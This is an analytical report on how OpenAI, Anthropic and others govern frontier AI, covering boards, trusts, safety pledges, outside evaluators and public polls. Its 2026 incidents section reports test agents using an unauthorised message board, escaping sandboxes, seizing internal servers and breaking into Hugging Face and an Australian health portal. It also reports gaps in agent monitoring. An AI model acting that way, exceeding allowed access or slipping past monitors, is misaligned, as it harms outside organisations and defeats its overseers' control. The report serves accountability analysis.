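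The arrangement's main weakness is that most of the overseers belong to the body they oversee. When it took effect, most of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, did not. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who became a Foundation director in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, but said of directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The Foundation also has a financial interest in avoiding a long pause, which could reduce the value of the shares that pay for its charitable work.

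OpenAI may also try to renegotiate its agreement with the attorneys general. A critic told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised by such a request if the company's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable valuation.

Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued it, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. A federal judge refused in March 2025 to block the restructuring while the case continued, and in January 2026 she sent his claims to a jury. The lawsuit has not undone the settlement, and in November 2026 the Foundation still had its stake in the company and its power over the company's directors.

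### Anthropic's trust, founders and shareholders

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The prospectus it had filed in October set out five classes of stock, three of which determine who controls the company:

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the single Class T share. Its trustees use that share to elect and remove a majority of the directors, four out of seven.
- The seven co-founders hold the single Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock.
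- Everyone who owns Class A shares, including members of the public and the founders themselves, divides the remaining 49.9%.

At Anthropic, employees other than the founders hold a class of shares with limited votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and other business partners mostly hold shares with no vote. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

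Any four of Anthropic's seven founders can decide how to vote the Class F share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, so no single founder controls it. If most of them cannot agree, its votes are generally split the way Class A holders split theirs. But the founders left OpenAI together, and some have known one another for more than a decade, so they may well share blind spots.

The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each founder, which together make up about a tenth of the company. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the listing, each founder's shares would be worth roughly $21 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion.

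The trustees, by contrast, have no financial interest in Anthropic. Lichtenberg named four of them in October, with a fifth seat empty: the global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Anthropic created the trust in 2023, but the trust's appointees did not become a majority of the board until April 2026, as the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston noted on an online forum.

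The trust's majority on Anthropic's board depends on a seat it does not fully control. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a retelling of an Associated Press story, reports that the trust elects three directors by itself. It also nominates a fourth, who holds the board's seventh seat, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) likewise reports that the proposed charter gives the trust a board majority but requires additional approval for one seat.

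The Associated Press expected the founders to control the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to do this committee's work, but it exempts companies in which one holder elects most of the board. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee. Because the trust elects most of the board, a founder can therefore help decide who fills one of the trust's seats.

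Shareholders might also be able to change the trust. The lawyers who helped design it explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" to protect investors. The required supermajority was to grow over time. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure now requires substantial agreement among several parties, so investors probably can't do it alone.

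### Who could block a risky release

Suppose Anthropic's testers think a new model would help criminals carry out cyberattacks, while the company's executives consider the safeguards good enough. The Frontier Red Team analyses such capabilities before each release, but under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement about whether the risk assessment and the plans based on it are adequate.

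The trustees have a direct veto in one situation. Both the board and the trust must approve the report if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that its model adds relatively little danger because other developers' systems already make the risk unavoidable. Executives could avoid this requirement by relying on the strength of their safeguards instead. Sharma asks who would ensure that the company obtained the approvals before going ahead.

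In other cases the trustees can act only through the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) found that the filing gives them no authority over strategy or daily management. The board supervises the executives and could replace them, but Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring executives to defer to the board on a release.

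If the board did vote, stopping the release would take four of the seven directors. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of the three seats that the founders control. If all three of those directors supported the release, all four on the trust's side would have to oppose it, including the one whose appointment needed the committee's consent. If that director backed the executives, the trustees could not choose a replacement without the committee. They could replace their other three directors, but that would not change the majority.

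Shareholders would have little chance of intervening. To enforce the trust agreement in court, an outside investor or group of investors must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and must keep that stake throughout the case. A stake that size would probably cost tens of billions of dollars at Anthropic's valuation.

At OpenAI, too, staff advise and the chief executive then decides, but a committee outside the company has explicit power to stop a release.

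| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Who assesses the danger** | Safety Advisory Group | Frontier Red Team and other staff |
| **Who makes the decision** | Chief executive or someone he designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| **Who could stop a release** | The Foundation's safety committee or the company's board | The board, and the trust if the case relies heavily on risks from rivals |
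| **Who chooses the company's directors** | The Foundation | The trust, with committee consent for one seat, and the founders |
| **Overseers' financial interest** | The Foundation owns 26% of the company | Trustees have none, but founders own about a tenth |

OpenAI's committee has clearer authority, while Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the company's profits. A structure with both features would be stronger than what either company has now.

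Outsiders cannot tell from a company's published documents how often its oversight committee prevents something dangerous. The committee can do its job without a vote if executives drop risky plans because they expect it to reject them. It may also approve whatever the executives want. Outsiders cannot distinguish these cases because companies do not have to publish their committees' discussions.

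Overseers may also hesitate to order a pause that would cause a financial crisis. Sharma suggests that, before approving a launch, boards ask their finance chief to work out what a 90-day delay would cost, including computing bills and promises to customers. NDTV Profit puts Anthropic's cloud liabilities at $750 billion. With commitments that large, even a director with no shares might worry that a long delay would ruin the company.

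During OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's top lawyer, Brian Israel, told anxious investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Its trustees could not dismiss the chief executive over a weekend, because they would have to act through the board. This makes a sudden dismissal less likely but no easier to carry out, because if the board did dismiss him, employees would be as free to leave as OpenAI's were.

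### Founder and parent control elsewhere

At Meta, Google and xAI, no outside foundation or trust appoints the directors. Mark Zuckerberg has about three-fifths of the votes at Meta, where he is chairman and chief executive. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have just over half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, spent years seeking more legal independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting it.

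Musk's xAI was a public benefit corporation too, but it gave up that status in 2024, when Musk was already suing OpenAI for putting profit before its mission. SpaceX, which he also runs, took over xAI in February 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts SpaceX's share offering, which concentrated power in Musk, with Anthropic's, which divides it among seven people.

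Because Zuckerberg has a secure voting majority at Meta, he could delay a dangerous model for a year and shareholders could complain but not remove him. The same security protects a founder who ignores a warning. For years Meta resisted shareholders who wanted votes on children's safety, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic's founders ask the public to accept a similar arrangement because they consider themselves "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." That may be true of these seven founders, but nobody outside the company can replace them if it isn't.

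### Safety promises under competition

Some voluntary promises failed without any formal change of policy. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported the next year that the team had never received close to that amount. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and one of its leaders, Jan Leike, left for Anthropic after writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Altman agreed that the company had much more to do.

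Anthropic made a more precise promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It said it would pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their capabilities. The policy did constrain the company for a time. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, so it released the model with the stronger protections the policy required. Eight days before the release, however, it had narrowed the policy's security standard to exclude theft by some kinds of insider.

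In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the pledge to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on publishing regular risk reports and a list of safety goals.

Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense when competitors were "blazing ahead". Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, warned the magazine that without a fixed threshold, the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

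There is some support for each side in the formal models of AI races. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down, the others slow down by less, so Anthropic had reason to doubt that pausing alone would achieve much. But a promise to pause only with a large lead does not apply in a close race, when the pressure to cut precautions is greatest. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm commitment should lead rivals to slow down too, an advantage that the conditional promise gives up.

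Other developers have policies that take competitors into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed it to reduce its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Under Google's 2025 framework, its adoption of some protections could depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Under Meta's framework that year, the company assessed whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that a competitor's model already posed might not count.

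The companies can reasonably reply that a safeguard achieves little if criminals can get the same help from another company's model. This argument is strong when the other model is as capable and as easy to obtain, but weaker when that model is less reliable or harder to use, or when a second dangerous model would give attackers another chance to find a gap in someone's defences.

Clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker could lower standards across the industry. If three developers' safeguards stop 99%, 95% and 60% of dangerous requests, and the first two may relax theirs as long as they stay above the worst, both could fall to 61%. OpenAI requires that such a change not meaningfully increase overall risk, which ought to prevent so large a drop, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the change met that requirement.

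A company may pause work even without a binding pledge. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026, though neither had promised to do so in every dangerous situation. A written pledge gives outsiders a standard for judging whether the company has broken its word, but a company that can rewrite the pledge at any time can remove that standard when it becomes burdensome.

### Independence from investors and accountability to the public

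Anthropic described its trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI" when it announced Bernanke's appointment. The trustees may be an effective check on investors, because the trustees hold no shares and investors' money gives investors no power over them. But the founders helped choose the first trustees, and under the 2023 design the trustees elect their own successors. Frazier called selecting five people to make such important decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

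As a trustee, Bernanke is independent of Anthropic's investors, much as he was independent of the banks he supervised as chairman of the Federal Reserve. But a president nominated him to the Fed, the Senate confirmed him, and he regularly had to answer questions from Congress. No elected official has any part in appointing or questioning him as a trustee, and citizens who think the trustees too lax or too cautious have no way to replace them.

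OpenAI's Foundation is also largely self-governing, since its directors choose new directors. But it is a charity, and elected attorneys general can enforce a charity's obligations. In 2025, this gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware enough influence to preserve the Foundation's control of OpenAI and obtain new safety powers. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general had the same opportunity to set terms for it.

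Even at OpenAI, this public accountability is narrow. The attorneys general can hold the company to its charitable mission and to the promises it made to them, but they have no general authority to decide how much risk it may take. They answer only to the voters of their own states. Delaware has about a million residents, roughly 0.3% of the American population, and it has influence over OpenAI because the company chose to incorporate there.

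## The 2026 incidents and pauses as evidence

In 2026, AI systems that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers, and both companies then paused some of their work. These cases provide some evidence about whether anyone with the power to stop a dangerous project used it in time, and how soon the people at risk found out.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI describes the tests that led to the July break-in at Hugging Face as routine. Its staff were testing agents, AI models set up to carry out tasks by themselves, on a set of 898 hacking problems called ExploitGym. They had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. Most of the trouble came from a research model that only a few employees used and that OpenAI never intended to release. The company needed no outside permission for the tests, and Hugging Face had not agreed to bear any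 of the risk.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and some forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | An alert led security staff to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
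| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software server | Took the server offline and tightened its security |
| 7 July | | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to the agents' activity | Began stopping the tests and told Hugging Face |
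| 21 July | | Told the public |

OpenAI's security team made the connection, and the company told its victim the same day. But OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings, according to Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the leaders handling the 5 July incident had not understood the significance of the message board another team had seen in May.

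Some of the causes were technical errors that any organisation could make. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in another company's software, which a government laboratory could easily have used too. The tests were also badly designed. Of the 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board during the breach. Agents that kept trying to solve an impossible problem turned to increasingly risky methods.

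OpenAI also made choices that had little to do with unknown flaws. It says the safeguards on its released products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it had not applied them to these tests. Outsiders get much of the benefit of monitoring, but this only partly explains the choice, since the agents also seized control of some of OpenAI's own systems. The company had good selfish reasons to watch the agents more closely and still didn't, so it probably underestimated the danger.

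An elected board would not have helped much on 27 June, because boards do not supervise on-call shifts, but a rule made in advance might have. If OpenAI had been required to halt any test in which an agent reached the internet without permission, and to report it to an outside body, that requirement would have applied more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Staff would still have had to recognise what they were seeing. A company could adopt such a rule without democratic involvement, but it could then also relax the rule when tests fell behind schedule.

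Testing models just before release would not have helped. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, made this point in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo had an interest in the argument because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside a company. But it is right about this case, because federal pre-release testing would probably never have reached a model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Both OpenAI's blueprint and the Gottheimer bill would make such testing compulsory.

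### The independent investigation

OpenAI let two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety non-profits, spend six days at the company. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used the message board. They also reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted.

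Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, noted in his summary of the *Brief independent investigation* that OpenAI had limited the scope to 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research's version (2026) gives a longer period, starting on 26 June. Either way, the investigation left out the warning signs in May and the company's response after the attack. It also focused mainly on how the agents behaved, so the public still relies largely on OpenAI for an account of who knew what.

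METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reported that a full investigation could take weeks or months and would examine whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. At present, the developer decides whether to allow such an investigation.

### Australia and Anthropic

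In June, OpenAI agents gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. California has since alleged that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites that month, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

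Australia waited between 10 and 40 days to hear from OpenAI about the Medicare incident, depending on when in August the company found out. Hugging Face heard within a day, but The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that it had already detected the break-in itself and gone to law enforcement, so OpenAI would have found it hard to keep quiet. In the Medicare case, the government seems to have depended on OpenAI to disclose the incident.

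More public control might not have prevented the access in June, which was the same kind of failure as the others, but it could well have shortened the wait for notice. European data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data it holds, and a legislature could set AI developers a similar deadline for warning their victims. With earlier notice, officials could have checked sooner for damage and told anyone whose information was exposed.

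On 30 July, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests that staff had set up wrongly, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). As at OpenAI, the company's own staff ran the tests and decided what counted as safe, and the organisations at risk had no say. A misconfigured test is the clearest example here of an error that could happen under any system of government.

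The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the Hugging Face revelations as setting off a wave of similar admissions. If one company's disclosure prompted others to look for their own incidents or to publish them, a standing duty to look and report might have produced the same information earlier.

The two companies choose their boards differently, yet both failed to stop their agents from affecting outsiders within a few months of each other. This is weak evidence that who elects the directors makes little difference to everyday mistakes in a research department.

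### California's investigation

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the foundation that controls it, calling the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

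California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If so, the public had heard about roughly a third of them. Not all of these incidents were successful attacks, and some may have been trivial. Still, the larger figure became public because an elected official with the power to issue subpoenas had asked.

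California alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and that it answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI had said in October that it would cooperate.

The penalties alone would give OpenAI little reason to change. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by OpenAI and one by its foundation, the total would be $400,000. A court could count violations differently, and California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. An injunction could matter more than the penalties or the lost profits, since a court could use it to set conditions on how the company tests its models.

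### The pauses

Both companies stopped some work. On 25 July, OpenAI halted all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the breach and of models derived from it. In August, it paused one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it recounted in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

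OpenAI's new precautions did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent in a training run got out of its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours, until human reviewers intervened. If that is accurate, the company had a working alarm but no automatic stop, and an outside inspector could have checked for this beforehand.

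OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models had tools, and said it would restart once it was confident in additional safeguards. Days later, news broke that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is probably the best evidence of restraint in the record, because OpenAI gave up a planned product because of test results, before the model had harmed any customer.

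The other pauses are harder to interpret because OpenAI may have had several motives. They came after harm to outsiders, but OpenAI also had its own systems to protect, since agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters by 19 July. It also faced possible lawsuits and angry customers. A pause that protects shareholders may protect everyone else just as effectively, but a company is least likely to pause for that reason when the danger falls entirely on strangers who do not know about it.

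### Calls to slow down

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI models should improve more slowly. He proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies, coordinating safety limits across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman agreed within hours that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and made the same pledge, and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right."

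None of them committed to slowing down by a specific amount. Evaluators probably won't end the race by themselves, because allowing inspections doesn't reduce the reward for finishing first.

Landemore and Tang noted that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international slowdown. The signers may not be typical of their colleagues, but they included people with inside knowledge of the work, and they asked the government to act rather than trusting their employers to slow down on their own.

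Employees who take concerns outside a company may put their jobs at risk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC story. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. If he is right, evaluators could have access to the documents and still miss what staff know.

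### Whether the companies kept their pledges

Anthropic acted on its pledge in just under five weeks. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. CNA reported in *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026) that the team's six members received company computers, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

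OpenAI took nine weeks and offered less. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, it named four assessors:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers.
- METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, and also its monitoring.
- Transluce, a research group, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour, as it explained in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
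- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help to find faults during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

METR's terms at Anthropic differ from those Apollo accepted at OpenAI. Infobae set out METR's terms in *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), and Apollo described its own in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and on social media.

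| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people for four months |
| **Talking to staff** | As with a colleague, except on certain subjects | Freely with approved staff; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others |
| **What the company can remove from reports** | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
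| **What the evaluator can say about removals** | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee had told Apollo in June that on-call staff were letting a suspicious test continue, and Apollo had no other proof, it could have reported only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

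Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she asked readers to imagine being an "employee" without that access. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

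In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme because OpenAI had set it up voluntarily, but judged that it did not meet Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. His verdict seems fair, because Altman had promised employee-like access, and an employee who needed approval to talk to most colleagues would struggle to do the job.

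An earlier trial shows that outsiders given access can find serious faults within weeks. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored, as The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its products, though the researchers had not checked the fixes. But the public got only a broad summary of the 61-page report OpenAI received, and the researchers could not independently reveal what OpenAI had removed.

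Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR can publish a warning Anthropic dislikes, but it cannot stop a training run. Anthropic also chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. Some critics doubt that evaluators working on these terms could reassure a rival company or government.

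### Two readings of the record

Critics can say that these companies decided alone how much risk to impose on strangers, and often when to tell them. The evidence for this is strong. OpenAI's own account shows that its staff let the tests continue after a warning and restarted them after a serious internal break-in, so the criticism does not depend on bad motives or on California winning its case.

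The companies stopped expensive work, published embarrassing details and let outsiders in, with little or no legal compulsion. This counts against the view that competition makes any restraint impossible. In its technical report, OpenAI admitted more than many companies would after a security failure. But when companies are free to decide whether to pause, their executives can also consider a pause and reject it, and the public would seldom hear about it.

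More accountability would probably have helped most with disclosure, where deadlines and subpoenas work well. It might have prevented the Hugging Face attack if it had produced a strict rule for stopping tests. It seems less likely to have prevented the original technical errors.

This evidence comes from a handful of cases at two companies, which supplied most of the facts themselves. A developer that searches its records carefully will report more incidents than one that doesn't, so incident counts can't show which is safer. There is also no publicly controlled frontier laboratory for comparison. The nearest equivalent may be the Atomic Energy Commission, which hid the warning about the Detroit reactor. A government laboratory that was similarly secretive might have told Australia later than OpenAI did.

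## What surveys of the public, experts and AI staff show

Several pollsters found in September and October 2026 that most Americans want AI companies to move more slowly and to meet safety standards set by others. The Hugging Face breach and the calls for a slowdown were still in the news at the time.

*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites two of these polls to argue that executives and officials are ignoring what the public wants. One is from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The pollster's release confirms that 86% of adults would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% would not. The other is a Wall Street Journal poll, for which Austin gives no sample size or question wording. In it, 57% favoured immediate federal regulation, and 63% favoured a pause in AI development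 and data-centre construction so that safeguards could catch up. The 63% figure covers both, so it does not show how many people would pause AI development alone.

Other pollsters asked about speed differently. Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose between safety and staying ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The AP-NORC Center asked whether the present pace was right, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The table also includes an older poll from Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and one from Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025). The last two answers to Quinnipiac's question about pace come from Sada El-Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

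| Poll | Date and sample | Question, condensed | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September 2026; US adults | What should US companies do about powerful AI? | Stop until someone can evaluate its safety 30%, slow down for the same reason 47%, keep the current pace 14%, speed up 5% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September 2026; 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | Good 55%, bad 13%, unsure or no answer 32% |
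| Reuters/Ipsos | Same | Which matters more, safe development or staying ahead of the world? | Safe development 73%, staying ahead 23% |
| AP-NORC | Released October 2026; US adults | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025; 1,001 registered voters | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China? | Careful about 80%, rapid about 20% |
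| Demand Progress | October 2025; 2,000 adults | Must companies "prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public"? | Yes 76%, no 12%, unsure 12% |

Support for slowing or stopping AI development ranges from 55% to 77% across surveys, partly because about a third of the Reuters/Ipsos sample took no side. Very few people would stop it completely, according to a mid-September YouGov survey of 2,051 adults reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

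Some poll sponsors had an interest in the results. Demand Progress is a campaign group, and the AI Policy Institute favours caution. The institute reported in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered. GBH (2026) reported that Anthropic paid for a Massachusetts poll in which 75% of voters supported a state AI bill. Sponsors can choose questions that favour their position, but sponsorship is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, because news organisations and a university found similar majorities.

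### What people would give up

Survey answers are usually more informative when the question mentions a drawback, as Quinnipiac's did, but slower development is not a drawback to someone who already thinks AI is developing too fast. The 86% result is therefore weak evidence of whether people would accept a later cure for a disease, or a Chinese lead in AI, in return for stricter standards.

Americans' answers about competing with China in AI depend on whether they have to choose between competition and safety. When Reuters/Ipsos and Fox made them choose, they put safety first by about three or four to one. When pollsters asked about competition separately, 69% told Quinnipiac it was important to compete with China in AI, and most of the CBS sample thought the United States must develop AI faster than China does. Gallup likewise found that Americans preferred to keep safety rules even if that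 slowed development, while 79% wanted American AI to be ahead of other countries'. These polls do not show whether voters would still support a slowdown that China refused to join.

People also tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. In a survey from 29 May to 1 June 2026, YouGov (2026) showed Americans statements about AI without saying who had made them. Some 83% agreed with the pope that AI cannot know what love or friendship means, and 65% agreed with an optimistic comment by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but legislators can learn little from either result about what to do.

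Two polls from 2023 suggest that some of these opinions may be weakly held. In January, Monmouth University asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and found 55% in favour and 41% against. In July, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,001 voters about a federal AI agency. Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023) reported that 56% were in favour and 14% against, which leaves 30% who took neither side. The questions were not identical, but many of those who opposed the agency in Monmouth's poll may have had no firm view.

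### The midterm elections

In NBC's November 2026 exit poll, 56% of voters considered "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Hickok and Rotenberg's *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports a similar result for data centres alone, though voters considered other issues more important.

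Opposition to data centres is poor evidence of what the public thinks about frontier AI research. In August, survey researchers asked 1,000 adults about data centres in their communities and let them explain their answers. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports that 65% were opposed. Environmental damage came up in 28% of the answers, quality of life in 15% and utility bills in 10%. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Someone who opposes a data centre because of noise may have no opinion on how OpenAI tests its agents.

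AI also ranks low when voters compare it with other issues. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI ranked last of 13 issues. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* mentions a Wisconsin poll in which data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. These rankings are consistent with the exit polls, because a voter can call AI a major factor and still care more about other issues.

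AI's low priority among voters matters because politicians can often ignore a majority that votes on other issues. Nearly three-quarters of voters told Quinnipiac they would be more likely to support a candidate who wanted stricter AI guardrails, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). This does not show that many of them would leave their party over the issue.

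### Who should be in charge

The public agrees on caution but is divided over who should enforce it. In a December 2025 Fox News poll on who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about a tenth wanted no regulation. In an early 2026 Fox News poll, 63% of voters said they lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

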